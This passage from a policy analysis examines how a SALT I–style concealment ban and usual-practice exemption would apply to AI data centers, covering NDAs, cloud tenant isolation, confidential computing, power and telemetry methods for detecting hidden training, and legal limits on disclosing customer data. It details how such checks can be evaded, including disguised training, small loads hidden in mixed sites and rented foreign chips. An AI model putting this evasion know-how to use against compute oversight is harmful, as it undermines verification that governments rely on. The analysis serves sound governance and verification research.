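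Nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) with local governments keep such names secret. The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Economic Development* cites research by Eric Bonds and Viktor Newby on Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centers. They found NDAs in 25 of 31 localities with an existing, approved or proposed data center. The League of Minnesota Cities' *Lawmakers Consider Limits on Local Government Use of Nondisclosure Agreements* reports that local officials in Minnesota said they could not comment publicly on several projects because they had signed NDAs. Developers have ordinary commercial reasons for this secrecy, such as keeping land prices down and competitors uninformed. Critics object that residents learn about a project too late to influence it.

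Lawmakers have begun to object too. *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* (Miller, 2026) reported in August that legislators in more than a dozen states had introduced bills against such NDAs, and that only Delaware's had cleared a legislature. That bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 312* (2026), would bar state and local agencies from signing NDAs that keep information about data centers of 100 MW or more from the public. The state House passed it 37 to 3 on June 24, according to LegiScan's *DE SB312* (2026). The threshold leaves out many sites that could matter under an AI agreement, since a 90 MW data center could hold around 90,000 H100s.

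An earlier version of Florida's bill, the Florida Senate's *CS for CS for SB 484* (2026), would have prohibited agencies from signing non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) that restrict what they can tell the public. The law that Governor Ron DeSantis signed in May does not ban NDAs, according to Florida Phoenix's *Florida has a new law regulating AI data centers* (2026). Florida also lets economic development agencies withhold, for 12 months, certain information about a business that is considering a move to the state. The new law keeps this rule but no longer lets agencies extend the period by another 12 months for data centers, according to *Florida Senate Bill 484*, a summary by the law firm Carlton Fields.

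A North Dakota bill that would ban NDAs for industrial projects gained something much like a usual-practice exemption. An amendment introduced in September 2026 would still allow NDAs for information that state law already treats as confidential. News From The States (2026) reported a warning that, without the amendment, the state-owned Bank of North Dakota could promise confidentiality to a farm applying for a loan but not to an ethanol plant. The amendment is better drafted than the 1972 sentence because anyone can look up what state law protects, without having to establish what officials used to do.

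Even so, such laws may remain rare. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) counted about 473 data-center bills in the 2026 legislatures, of which 47 had passed by the end of July. Limits on NDAs were among the new themes, but most attention went to data centers' effects on electricity, water and neighborhoods.

### Security at the site

Fences, guards and controlled entry are standard at commercial data centers, partly because customers ask for them and auditors check them. Security cameras are also standard. These measures protect against ordinary theft and sabotage, and increasingly against theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model), but they don't prevent satellites from photographing the roof.

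Network separation varies more. Operators commonly manage machines over a separate network from the one that carries customers' traffic. Commercial AI systems are rarely isolated from the internet completely, since most customers reach them over it, but systems for classified work usually are. Amazon has run an isolated cloud for American intelligence agencies since 2014, so government-only facilities are also an established practice.

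Electromagnetic shielding is metal in the walls or around equipment that contains the faint signals computers give off, which a nearby eavesdropper might otherwise pick up. Some government facilities that handle secrets have it. For commercial AI data centers, it is mostly a recommendation, as is completely isolating the systems that hold the most valuable models.

### The SALT I test

Suppose governments signed an AI agreement at the end of 2026 that copied the 1972 ban and exemption and used the signing date as the baseline. Whether each practice could continue would depend on whether anyone meant it to hide something, whether it impeded national technical means (NTM), whether it already existed on that date, and whether it counted as construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul.

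| Practice | How common in 2025–2026 | Meant to hide something? | Impedes NTM? | Existed at signature? | On the SALT I list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windowless halls | Standard | Rarely | Very little | Yes | Yes, construction |
| Cooling or substations indoors | Common in some designs and climates | Usually not | Yes, by hiding signs of a site's size | Yes | Yes, construction |
| On-site power | Growing | No | No; turbines are visible | Yes | Building it, yes; running it, no |
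| Undisclosed addresses | Common | Yes | Indirectly | Yes | No |
| Project names and shell companies | Common during planning | Yes | Indirectly | Yes | Doubtful; planning comes before construction |
| NDAs with local governments | Common, with limits proposed in some states | Yes | Indirectly | Yes | Doubtful, for the same reason |
| Guards, cameras, restricted entry | Standard | Yes, from intruders | No | Yes | No, operation |
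| Separate networks | Partial separation common; full isolation mainly in government | Yes, from intruders | Only if NTM includes cyber operations | Partial separation, yes; isolation, at few sites | Installing them, perhaps; running them, no |
| Electromagnetic shielding | Some government sites; mostly recommended elsewhere | Yes, from eavesdroppers | Only if NTM includes signals collection | At few sites | Yes, construction |
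| Government-only facilities | Established for secret work | Yes | Depends on the measures used there | Yes | Building them, yes; running them, no |

Companies deliberately use project names and NDAs to hide information, mainly from rivals and residents. They withhold documents, and reading documents is not a national technical means of verification (NTM). But the secrecy also makes sites somewhat harder to find by satellite. The Federation of American Scientists warns that satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because the buildings can look too generic. Analysts who know the county can find a site quickly. Epoch AI, for example, read that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, and recognized buildings like ones it had seen in Indiana. A foreign government could therefore argue that hiding an address impedes NTM, but the argument is weak because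 the building remains in plain view.

The exemption would not cover most security, because guarding a building is part of operating it, and operation is not on the SALT I list. But a state needs an exemption only for something the ban would otherwise prohibit, and guards need none because they do not interfere with satellite monitoring.

The exemption matters much more if NTM includes cyber operations and signals collection, as in the two drafts connected with MIRI, because a foreign government could then call an isolated network concealment. Copying the 1972 SALT I wording would protect very little of what security staff do. Shielding built into a wall would count as construction and might be exempt, but a rule against connecting the same room to the internet would not be, although it protects the same secrets from the same people.

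Limiting the exemption to practices in use when the agreement was signed would also freeze security at a level that many specialists consider too low. Most commercial operators have not yet adopted shielding or full isolation. A company that installed them in 2026 could call them current practice, while a competitor that installed them in 2028 would have to defend them under the ban as a change. Discouraging these measures would hurt the agreement itself. Scher and Thiergart want strong security to keep model weights inside data centers, because inspectors can then monitor a model by monitoring the places that hold it.

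### Enclosed cooling at eleven sites

The hardest practices to judge are those that hide useful information for an innocent reason. Suppose a company has a 20 MW data center next to a suburb. Neighbors complain about the noise from the rooftop fans, so in 2025 the company builds a sound-absorbing enclosure over them, with a solid top and vents along the sides. Governments sign the agreement at the end of 2026. Over the next three years, the company builds ten more data centers of 100 MW each, all with the same kind of enclosure. At Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio of 10,000 H100s to 10 MW, the capacity under enclosed roofs has grown from about 20,000 H100s to over a million.

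A foreign analyst can still see the generators and substations, and perhaps the heat from the vents, but can no longer count the fans, whose number is the best evidence of how much computing each site can support. In the terms American officials used in the 1970s, the enclosures impede verification without preventing it.

The company's simplest defense is that it was controlling noise, just as American officials said the Minuteman shelters kept out the weather. This is convincing for the original site, where the company has the complaints and probably an acoustic survey, but less so for a new site ten miles from the nearest house. An engineer could also object that open-topped walls around the fans would block much of the noise reaching people on the ground and leave the fans visible from above. The company may have a good answer, such as that apartment towers overlook the original roof,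 but it needs one for each site.

If that defense fails, the company's government can invoke the exemption. Putting up an enclosure is construction, so the SALT I wording applies, and the result depends on what the exemption protects.

If the exemption protects buildings, it exempts only the original enclosure. The company has to justify the other ten under the ban or leave their fans uncovered. This is grandfathering, and it is easy to check because a dated satellite image shows which roofs had enclosures at signing. But the company could still replace the original site's computers and cooling units with more powerful ones, and the enclosure would hide the change.

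The answer is less certain if the exemption protects designs. All ten new sites qualify if the design is a standard enclosure module and larger sites use more of them, but none qualify if the design includes its overall dimensions, because each site is several times larger than the original. The company's drawings could support either description. The EU's rule that a company may go on selling the same type and model of an AI system has a similar weakness, but a regulator there can compare one copy of a product with another, whereas a building five times the size of the original is not a copy in the same sense.

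If the exemption protects purposes, an enclosure's size doesn't matter. Any enclosure that actually controls noise qualifies, even if its design is new, but one in an empty desert probably does not. This reading is the fairest to the company but the most troublesome for a foreign government, which would have to judge noise levels and local regulations at each site and could not determine either from orbit. The company would also have a reason to build near houses, where an enclosure is more likely to qualify.

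The 1972 sentence refers to "practices", which fits designs and purposes better than individual buildings, but it does not specify whose practices count. The Soviet state ran its own shipyards and missile bases, so its practices were the country's practices. An AI agreement would bind governments, but private companies build most of the data centers. If one company's enclosure in 2025 makes enclosed cooling a current national practice, then every competitor can adopt it after signature, including those whose fans had always been in the open. If each company has its own baseline, a company founded in 2027 has no current practices, and neighbors of its data centers may have to put up with more noise than neighbors of an older firm's.

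## What a shared cloud hides

Suppose all of a data center's fans are in the open and a foreign analyst has correctly estimated how much power the site uses. If the site belongs to a multi-tenant cloud, that estimate covers hundreds or thousands of customers, or tenants, combined. One of them may be training a very large AI model while the others run websites and payrolls. The analyst cannot tell, and the provider may not know either, because cloud companies have spent years making it hard for their own staff to look at customers' work.

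### How a cloud runs a job

To run a job, a customer first opens an account with a name and a means of payment, and a large customer usually signs a contract too. The customer then specifies the number and type of machines and the region, and the provider's scheduling software allocates them. For a big training run, the software allocates machines that are close together on a fast network, because the chips have to exchange results constantly.

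The provider then isolates the tenant from everyone else. A program called a hypervisor divides each server into virtual machines, which behave like separate computers and cannot read each other's memory. A tenant with a big training run normally rents whole servers, but still shares the building and much of the network and storage.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has moved much of this work onto special hardware called the Nitro System, which it launched in 2017. All new types of AWS virtual machine have used Nitro since the start of 2018. According to AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators*, no AWS employee or system can log in to the host machines or read a tenant's memory or encrypted storage. Staff manage the machines through a fixed set of logged commands that cannot access customers' work.

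Encryption protects the tenant's data in storage and on the network. While the job runs, a meter records how many machines the tenant is using and for how long, and the provider multiplies those figures by a price to calculate the bill.

| Step | What the tenant can see | What the provider can see | What an inspector with access to the site and its records can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Its own details | Name, payment details, contract | The same, if the provider hands them over |
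| Allocation | Region, type and number of machines | Which machines, in which racks | The racks and cables, and the record of who is using them |
| Isolation | Its own virtual machines | That the machines are busy, but not with what | Busy machines that all look alike |
| Encryption | Its own data in readable form | Scrambled data, and how much of it moves | The same as the provider |
| Metering | Its own usage | Every tenant's usage | Usage records, to compare with power meters |
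| Billing | Its own bill | Every bill | Bills and payments, on request |

Satellite images don't show any of these steps. They show that a building is giving off heat, which looks the same no matter who is paying for the computing inside.

### Encrypting data in use

Ordinary encryption doesn't protect data while it is being used, because a chip normally has to decrypt data before it can compute with it. Confidential computing uses hardware that keeps data encrypted or isolated during use, so that the machine's operator cannot read it. The technique began with computers' main processors. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), NVIDIA extended it to AI chips with its Hopper generation because so much sensitive work had moved onto them. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists training data, model weights and users' prompts among the things the technology protects,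 including on machines that several customers share.

NVIDIA describes how this works on the H100. When the chip starts in its protected mode, the hardware takes a fingerprint of the firmware it loads. The chip then opens a secure connection to its driver, the software that controls it. The driver runs inside a protected area of the server's main processor. The chip also produces an attestation report, which is a signed list of fingerprints. The tenant can compare the report with the values it expects and release the key to its data only if they match. A tenant that holds its own keys can therefore use a provider's chips without letting the provider read the data.

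AWS uses the term more broadly, describing confidential computing as always on for every virtual machine that runs on Nitro. It offers extra tools that let customers check the state of a machine and manage their own keys. A customer can also lock out its own administrators. The basic protection depends on hardware that AWS designed, although AWS reports that outside firms, including NCC Group, have validated the design. A rival government might still suspect that a cloud company could build a way in if its own government ordered it to.

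Speed used to be a reason to leave such protections off. But NVIDIA found that they slowed its Blackwell chips only minimally when running a Qwen language model. NVIDIA has an interest in this result because it sells the chips, and its test covered answering users' queries, not training. If the result holds more widely, encryption in use could be routine by the time governments sign an AI agreement.

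The provider can still tell how much a tenant is using by counting the tenant's chips, timing their use, and measuring the power they draw and the traffic between them.

### Mixing, isolation and encryption

A cloud building is therefore opaque because the provider mixes many kinds of work in it, isolates tenants from each other and from its own staff, and lets tenants encrypt data in use. Of these, only the mixing clearly affects what a foreign government can learn from overhead.

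Scher and Thiergart point out that checks based on a data center's total power would be ineffective if the site also ran non-AI work that uses a lot of power. An inspector who knows only that a site draws 100 megawatts (MW) cannot tell how much of that goes to AI. Scher and Thiergart propose "no colocation," which means building data centers solely for AI and keeping other computing elsewhere.

Isolation and encryption don't change anything a satellite could photograph, but they matter if national technical means (NTM) include signals and cyber collection, as in the two drafts connected with MIRI. Baker and colleagues also count cyber and signals intelligence among national intelligence activities, one of their six layers of verification. A spy who took over a cloud administrator's account would face the same barriers as the administrator, while one who intercepted the traffic would get encrypted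 data and could measure its volume.

The agreement may also rely on reports from cloud providers. An honest provider can report that a tenant used 10,000 chips for 90 days, but not what the chips computed if the provider has deliberately given up the ability to find out.

### A 14 MW run at a 100 MW site

Suppose a tenant rents 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and trains a model on them for 90 days at 40 percent of their capacity. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run performs about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. At 1.4 kilowatts each, the chips draw 14 MW, which is 14 percent of the power of a 100 MW site.

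The 1.4 kilowatts per chip is an assumption that includes each chip's share of other equipment and cooling. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) describes a server with four H100s and two ordinary processors rated at 3.52 kilowatts, or 0.88 per AI chip. That leaves out memory, networking and cooling, so 1.4 is plausible but perhaps a little high. At 1 kilowatt per chip, which is Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio of 10 MW to 10,000 H100s, the run would take up 10 percent of the site.

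An analyst looking at the site from above would be unlikely to notice it, because it is smaller than the usual margin of error in Epoch AI's estimates for a site of this size. Moving it to its own building would not necessarily expose it either, because there are many data centers to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low.

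Yet the run would grossly violate both MIRI drafts. It would pass the reporting threshold of 10²² operations in about 42 minutes and the outright limit of 10²⁴ in just under three days, and it would finish at 31 times that limit.

A smaller run could break the same rule with much less power. On the same assumptions, about 320 chips drawing 0.45 MW, less than half a percent of the site's power, would reach 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. Scher and colleagues expect more from each chip. They estimate that 1,000 H100s could reach the limit in 12 days, which implies that about 130 could reach it in 90 days. No check on the total power of a large mixed site could reliably find a load that small, so the 14 MW example is a fairly easy case to detect.

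### Telling training from other work

Several experiments in 2026 tested whether physical measurements can reveal what a chip is doing without anyone reading the code. The results are promising, but most of the experiments involved a single chip or server.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran the experiment closest to a cloud provider's situation. They recorded nine readings that NVIDIA chips already produce once a second, such as power, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. The runs included ordinary training, inference (running a finished model), scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy, without access to anyone's data or model.

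Rahman and Tajdari then ran five rounds of disguising training and improving the classifier in response. In the hardest round, the person hiding the work could study the previous classifier's internals. The improved classifier caught 43 to 87 percent of those disguises when it had not seen them before. It caught at least 99.6 percent of disguised training spread over several chips, which is encouraging because a prohibited run would need many chips, although the largest servers they tested had only eight.

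A cloud provider would also have to deal with false alarms. The classifier mistook about 3 percent of other work for training. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 1,800 chips at any moment at a site with 60,000 chips doing other work. The bigger problem is that many tenants train models lawfully. The drafts limit the total for each run, so a provider has to work out which chips are training the same model, as well as detect that they are training something.

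The readings have to be accurate. A tenant who controls only its own programs would have trouble falsifying them, but an operator who controls the whole machine could give an inspector false ones. Confidential computing may also make it harder for the provider to get the readings. Software normally gets them through the chip's driver, which sits inside the tenant's protected area in NVIDIA's protected mode, so the provider would probably need another way to get them.

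An outside sensor removes the need to trust the machine. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. They used the current alone to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models their classifier had not seen. The clearest sign of training was the weight update, which never happens during inference.

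They also tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. A classifier not trained on the disguise it was tested on still detected three of the four at least 99 percent of the time. It detected the fourth 48 to 88 percent of the time, or at least 98 percent with an added rule for spotting weight updates. Gargiulo and Kulp acknowledge that an inspector would need physical access and probably a continuous presence on site. The example would take 10,000 probes, one per chip, and an inspector would not know in advance which 10,000 chips to choose.

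*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a method in which an inspector records a chip doing its permitted work, and a monitor later raises an alarm at anything that looks different. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

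This method depends on the reference recording. If the inspector forgets to record one kind of permitted work, the monitor raises an alarm almost constantly whenever that work runs. These false alarms are a nuisance, but they alert the inspector to the omission. If the operator corrupts the recording, the monitor can miss hidden training and give no sign that anything is wrong. The method would suit a site that runs a few standard models for months at a time, but it suits a public cloud poorly because tenants arrive every day with software that nobody has recorded.

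A single meter for the whole site would be much easier to install. Training has a rhythm because the chips alternate between heavy computing and exchanging results about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for following this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. On simulated data, the method found at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The best disguise hid training in 73 percent of five-minute samples, but the method still caught 87 percent of the runs using it within a day. In a small real training test, that disguise nearly doubled the computing needed to get the same result. It would extend the example tenant's 90 days to about 174.

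These results probably don't apply to the mixed site. In most of the simulations the main run used 90 percent of the computing power, and in the rest it used at least 20 percent. The run in the example uses 14 percent and shares the meter with thousands of other jobs. Some non-AI work also has a regular cycle that can trigger the alarm.

Measuring total energy is an even weaker check, because the energy used per operation varies. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, the same researchers (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studied how much hidden work an accurate power meter could rule out. For work in one number format on an NVIDIA A100, they measured between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. An inspector has to allow for the higher figure. If the declared work used only the lower amount, the difference could power hidden operations that use as little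 as 0.51 picojoules each.

Two things limit the hidden work. The spare energy grows with the amount of declared work, while the spare time on the chip shrinks. The limits meet when the declared work takes up 42 percent of the chip's capacity:

- Energy: 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51, plus 0.26 for uncertainty about the chip's idle power, is about 1.16.
- Time: (1 − 0.42) × 2 is 1.16, because the hidden work could use a format that runs twice as fast.

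The meter therefore cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of what the chip could do in its declared format. This worst case may be impossible to reach in practice, but a real test on an A100 reached 41 percent. Kimpson and colleagues could lower the ceiling to 5.9 percent by adding several conditions. One is that the inspector knows the chip's clock speed, which no current method can establish. They also have no such calculation for a whole site.

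*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may come to look more alike as methods for building and running models change. A classifier that inspectors tested thoroughly in 2026 could then become less reliable even if no one tries to disguise their workloads.

### Would the SALT I exemption cover isolation?

Tenant isolation looks like an ideal candidate for a usual-practice exemption. AWS was building it into all its new virtual machines eight years before the hypothetical signing at the end of 2026, and banks and hospitals rely on it. Encrypting data while AI chips process it is a newer practice, but it would also count as current on that date.

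The 1972 wording would still not cover either of them very well, because both are part of operating a cloud, as guards are part of operating a building. If national technical means (NTM) included cyber and signals collection, providers would want the drafters to add "operation" to the list.

Suppose the drafters did so, and a foreign government later asked what the 10,000 chips in the example had been doing. The host government could reply that the provider has no way to look, that creating one would mean redesigning the isolation system, and that under the exemption nobody has to change a current practice. This reply would be truthful and probably correct under the exemption's wording, and it would completely protect the prohibited run.

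In one respect this is worse than the problem with Soviet shipyards, because the exemption could hide a violation even from the government that invokes it. The Soviet government knew what was under its own roofs, but a government that defends tenant isolation may not know what the tenant is doing, and the provider may not know either.

A foreign government could argue that the exemption should depend on scale, since protecting a customer who rents 10,000 chips may be a different practice from protecting one who rents four. The Soviet side could have made a similar argument about the enlarged Minuteman shelters. The argument is weaker for cloud isolation, because isolation works the same way for both customers and large customers were already using it before signature.

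Forcing providers to weaken isolation for everyone would be a bad alternative. It would expose thousands of innocent tenants to spies and criminals to check a few large customers. It could also make model weights easier to steal.

Providers mix AI with other work to save money and to keep customers' data close to the chips that use it, so the practice is hard to call deliberate concealment. A ban modeled on SALT I would probably not cover it even without an exemption, although it is the only one of the three practices that clearly interferes with satellite monitoring.

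### Usage totals and separate halls

Isolation hides what a tenant computes, but the provider can still see how much computing the tenant uses. The simplest partial solution is to have providers report total usage. The run in the example takes 21.6 million chip-hours. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $43 million, and no provider would overlook a customer of that size. Providers already collect these figures for billing, so reporting them would take little technical work.

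Totals can only show that a violation was possible. A tenant that spent 90 days answering users' questions on 10,000 chips would have the same total as the one that trained a model. The drafts' low limit also makes the list of possible violators long. About 130 chips running at full capacity could reach 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. A site that used all of its 100 MW for AI could hold about 71,000 chips, enough for roughly 550 tenants of that size. Someone would have to look more closely at each tenant, and a tenant could avoid the list by splitting its run among several providers.

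A dishonest provider could leave the tenant out of its report. Separate halls for AI, each with its own power meter, would make that harder. According to *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, a server with four H100s, rated at 3.52 kilowatts, draws about 0.42 kilowatts when idle. If a provider claimed that 10,000 busy chips were idle, its servers would draw up to 8.8 megawatts when the inspector expected about 1 megawatt. In a mixed building, the provider could attribute the difference to ordinary servers.

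Separate halls would also make the rhythm of training easier to detect. In a 20 MW hall reserved for AI, the run in the example would account for 70 percent of the power, well within the range that Kimpson and colleagues simulated. But a separate hall only divides AI from other work. If the other 86 MW at the site also went to AI, separation wouldn't help, because the inspector would still have to tell one tenant's AI from another's. A provider could also declare the chips busy and describe the work as inference.

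In 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated separation as highly feasible within one to two years. They also saw a benefit in an emergency, since governments could switch off AI chips without cutting off unrelated services in the same building. Existing cloud providers would bear most of the cost because they would have to move equipment or build new halls. Customers might also find their AI chips farther from their data.

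Under an exemption like SALT I's, governments could not demand this change to construction practices by arguing that mixed buildings are a form of concealment. They could still require separation in its own article.

### Checks that keep the work private

Limiting network speeds would reveal less about a tenant than any inspection of its code. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into pods of about 128, with connections of 400,000 megabits per second inside each pod and 1 megabit per second to the outside. The slow connections could easily carry a chatbot's text, but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange during training. Inspectors could check the cables and switches without seeing anyone's model.

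The 10,000 chips in the example would form 79 pods. Scher and Thiergart aim to make large training runs about 100 times slower, which would stretch the 90 days to almost 25 years. They thought this could be set up with existing technology in less than a year. However, a single pod of 128 chips running at 40 percent of capacity would reach the drafts' limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 226 days without using the slow connections. Governments that kept such a low limit would need smaller pods or another check on each one. The slow connections would also hamper work with images and video, and tenants with permission to train large models would need an exception. New ways of training over slow networks could weaken the method further.

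The MIRI drafts already include rerunning part of the declared work, which could also protect privacy if it took place in a data center that both governments trust. That site would check the developer's record of the training run and report only whether the record is accurate and the run was within the rules. Scher and Thiergart estimated that this would take one to five years to develop. The tenant would also have to cooperate, because a provider that cannot read the tenant's data cannot hand over the record. Building a data center that both the United States and China trusted with their companies' models would probably be harder than writing the software.

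Confidential computing could eventually help inspectors as well as hinder them. Scher and Thiergart describe using it to test a model with code that both sides have approved, without giving either side access to the other's secrets. Similarly, an approved program inside the tenant's protected area might report how much training the tenant had done. NVIDIA's current attestation reports help a tenant confirm that the chip and its firmware are genuine, but they don't certify what the tenant trains or how much. Scher and Thiergart also doubted that existing chips were secure enough against a determined government.

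Baker and colleagues are similarly cautious, and expect that governments could probably get around both built-in chip features and outside sensors until researchers make substantial progress. Interviews and whistleblower programs need less preparation, and a 90-day run on 10,000 chips would normally involve quite a few people. But in a cloud, most of those people work for the tenant, and the provider's staff might know of nothing to report except the size of the tenant's bill.

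## Customer confidentiality and trade secrets

A compute provider's billing records show exactly who rented 10,000 chips and for how long, but the provider has usually promised to keep that information confidential and may be legally bound by that promise. Most duties of this kind allow disclosure when the provider's own government demands the information. Fewer allow it when the demand comes from a foreign government or an international agency, as it would under an AI agreement.

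### Where the duty of silence comes from

A cloud contract typically bars the provider from disclosing a customer's data except to run the service or obey the law. Large customers often negotiate further terms that keep the size of their purchases secret. Providers insist on the exception for legal orders because they can't promise to defy a court, but many agree to notify the customer first where the law allows it.

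Data-protection law covers people, not companies. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats the name of the employee who opened an account as personal data, but not the number of chip-hours the employer used. It allows disclosures that EU or national law requires, but a disclosure order from a court or agency outside the EU normally has to be based on an international agreement.

With some exceptions, the US Stored Communications Act of 1986 stops cloud providers from volunteering customers' files to anyone, or records about customers to American authorities. The authorities need a subpoena, court order or warrant. But the act defines a governmental entity as a federal, state or local one, so a provider may volunteer a customer's usage records to a foreign government but generally not to the FBI.

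Banking and professional secrecy laws apply first to the cloud provider's customer, but they can also bind the provider that holds the customer's data. Since 2017, the professional secrecy rules in Germany's criminal code have covered outside contractors who help lawyers and doctors with their work. Under Swiss law, bank employees and contractors can face up to three years in prison for revealing clients' affairs. A lawyer's privilege can override even a domestic court order, but it protects legal advice and seems very unlikely to cover the amount of computing a law firm bought.

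A dispute over the Swiss bank UBS shows how a foreign government can obtain confidential customer information. In 2009 the Swiss government agreed to give the United States details of about 4,450 accounts. A Swiss court ruled in January 2010 that the agreement could not extend an existing tax treaty to clients who had merely failed to declare their accounts. The two governments amended the agreement, the Swiss parliament approved it in June, and Switzerland gave the details to the United States.

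Some countries have laws aimed specifically at foreign demands for information. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids anyone to give data stored in China to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency without official approval. A French law of 1968 bars companies from giving foreign authorities economic or technical information whose disclosure would harm essential national interests, except under a treaty.

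Classified work is the hardest case, because a provider's staff can go to prison for describing it and only the government that classified it can release it. But that government would also be signing the AI agreement, so it could choose to release what the agreement requires.

| Source of the duty | What it protects | Demand from the provider's own government | Report to a foreign state or international body |
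|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Customer data, sometimes purchases | Yields | Yields if national law requires the report; otherwise a likely breach |
| GDPR | Personal data | Yields to a valid law | Usually needs an international agreement or another legal ground |
| US Stored Communications Act | Files and customer records | Yields to the right legal order | Blocks files without an agreed procedure; does not block other records |
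| Professional secrecy | Mainly advice and case files | Often resists | Resists |
| Swiss banking secrecy | Clients' identities and affairs | Yields | Blocks unless Swiss law or a treaty allows it |
| Chinese and French blocking laws | Data or sensitive business information | No obstacle | Blocks without approval (China) or a treaty (France) |
| Classification | Secret government work | Depends on the government | Blocks until that government releases it |

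Governments could remove most of these obstacles by legally requiring providers to report to a national authority, and then sharing the reports under the treaty. If an agreement only invited providers to report to an international agency, their customers could sue them for doing so.

### Silence is not concealment

A provider that declines to name a tenant hides nothing from satellites, because the fans, generators and power lines look the same as before. The SALT I ban on concealment protected national technical means of verification (NTM) and did not oblige anyone to answer questions. The Soviet delegation therefore did not violate the ban in 1972 when it neither confirmed nor denied the American list of test ranges.

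A clause copied from SALT I would therefore probably not prohibit customer confidentiality, so providers would not need an exemption for it. A false customer name is a harder case because it is plainly deceptive but impedes NTM only if a foreign agency was relying on the provider's records.

The opposite is true if the agreement requires governments to declare large tenants or admit inspectors. Silence is then a breach whatever the provider's reasons, and the 1972 exemption would not excuse it. Cloud companies would have to seek a separate exemption from the duty to report, which they have already argued over with the United States and the EU.

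### The American plan to identify foreign customers

On January 29, 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American companies that rent out computing to verify their foreign customers' identities. Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers* compares the plan to the checks banks run on customers to prevent money laundering. Providers would have to identify the person who benefits from each account and make sure that foreign resellers did the same. According to Clifford Chance's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024), they would also have to certify their procedures every year and could face civil or criminal penalties.

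Providers would keep most of the names in their own files, but they would have to report a foreign customer to Commerce if it was training a large AI model that someone could use for malicious cyber activity. President Biden's order of October 2023, one of the two orders behind the proposal, set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations for such models. The tenant that rented 10,000 chips for 90 days would have stayed well below that threshold, despite far exceeding the limit in the MIRI drafts.

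Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) notes that the commerce secretary could grant exemptions. The other underlying order, from January 2021, suggested exempting providers that follow good practices for deterring abuse of their services. This is almost the opposite of the 1972 approach, because a provider would earn the exemption by showing that its practices work, regardless of how long it had followed them.

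Commerce accepted comments until April 29, 2024, but no final rule appears to have followed. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* still described the plan as a proposal in a version available in April 2025. President Trump revoked the October 2023 order on January 20, 2025, removing much of the basis for the AI reports. The January 2021 order would still support the identity checks.

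### Renting chips that a company cannot buy

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The restrictions covered shipping chips but generally not renting them remotely, so Chinese organizations rented time on chips that stayed in other countries.

Reuters, citing public tender documents, reported in August 2024 that at least 11 Chinese organizations had sought restricted American technology or cloud services. Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) through a Chinese intermediary on an AWS account to use Nvidia A100 and H100 chips. AWS said it complied with American law.

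The same month, The Wall Street Journal described more than 300 servers with H100 chips in Brisbane, Australia, that were soon doing AI work for a company in Beijing. Contracts in this market could identify the parties only by strings of letters and numbers, and customers could pay in cryptocurrency. In 2025 the Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with 60 hard drives of training data and rented about 300 servers there. Later that year it reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had gained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Jakarta.

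Renting out the machines was generally lawful at the time. The Commerce Department had long held that letting a customer compute on a machine does not export it. The exceptions were mainly for work that supports military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, and the reports did not establish that these customers fell under them. Smuggling chips into China was illegal throughout.

The rules have changed less than one might expect. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued worldwide controls on AI chips that would also have placed conditions on cloud companies. On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind them. The same day, it warned that exporters and cloud companies might need a license if they knew that a Chinese company would use the chips to train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass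 destruction. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial training. In September 2024 and January 2026, the House of Representatives passed bills to extend export controls to remote access. Also in January 2026, the Commerce Department began considering sales of the H200 to China case by case, which may reduce demand for rented chips of that generation.

The Malaysian case is the most difficult for an AI agreement. A government watching China for new data centers would have seen nothing, and an eavesdropper would have had little traffic to measure because the engineers carried the data by hand. The Malaysian provider's customer records were probably the best evidence available. But a provider that checks only the name on the account may find a local subsidiary or a reseller, which is why the American proposal also covered the people behind the account.

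### Europe's confidential energy reports

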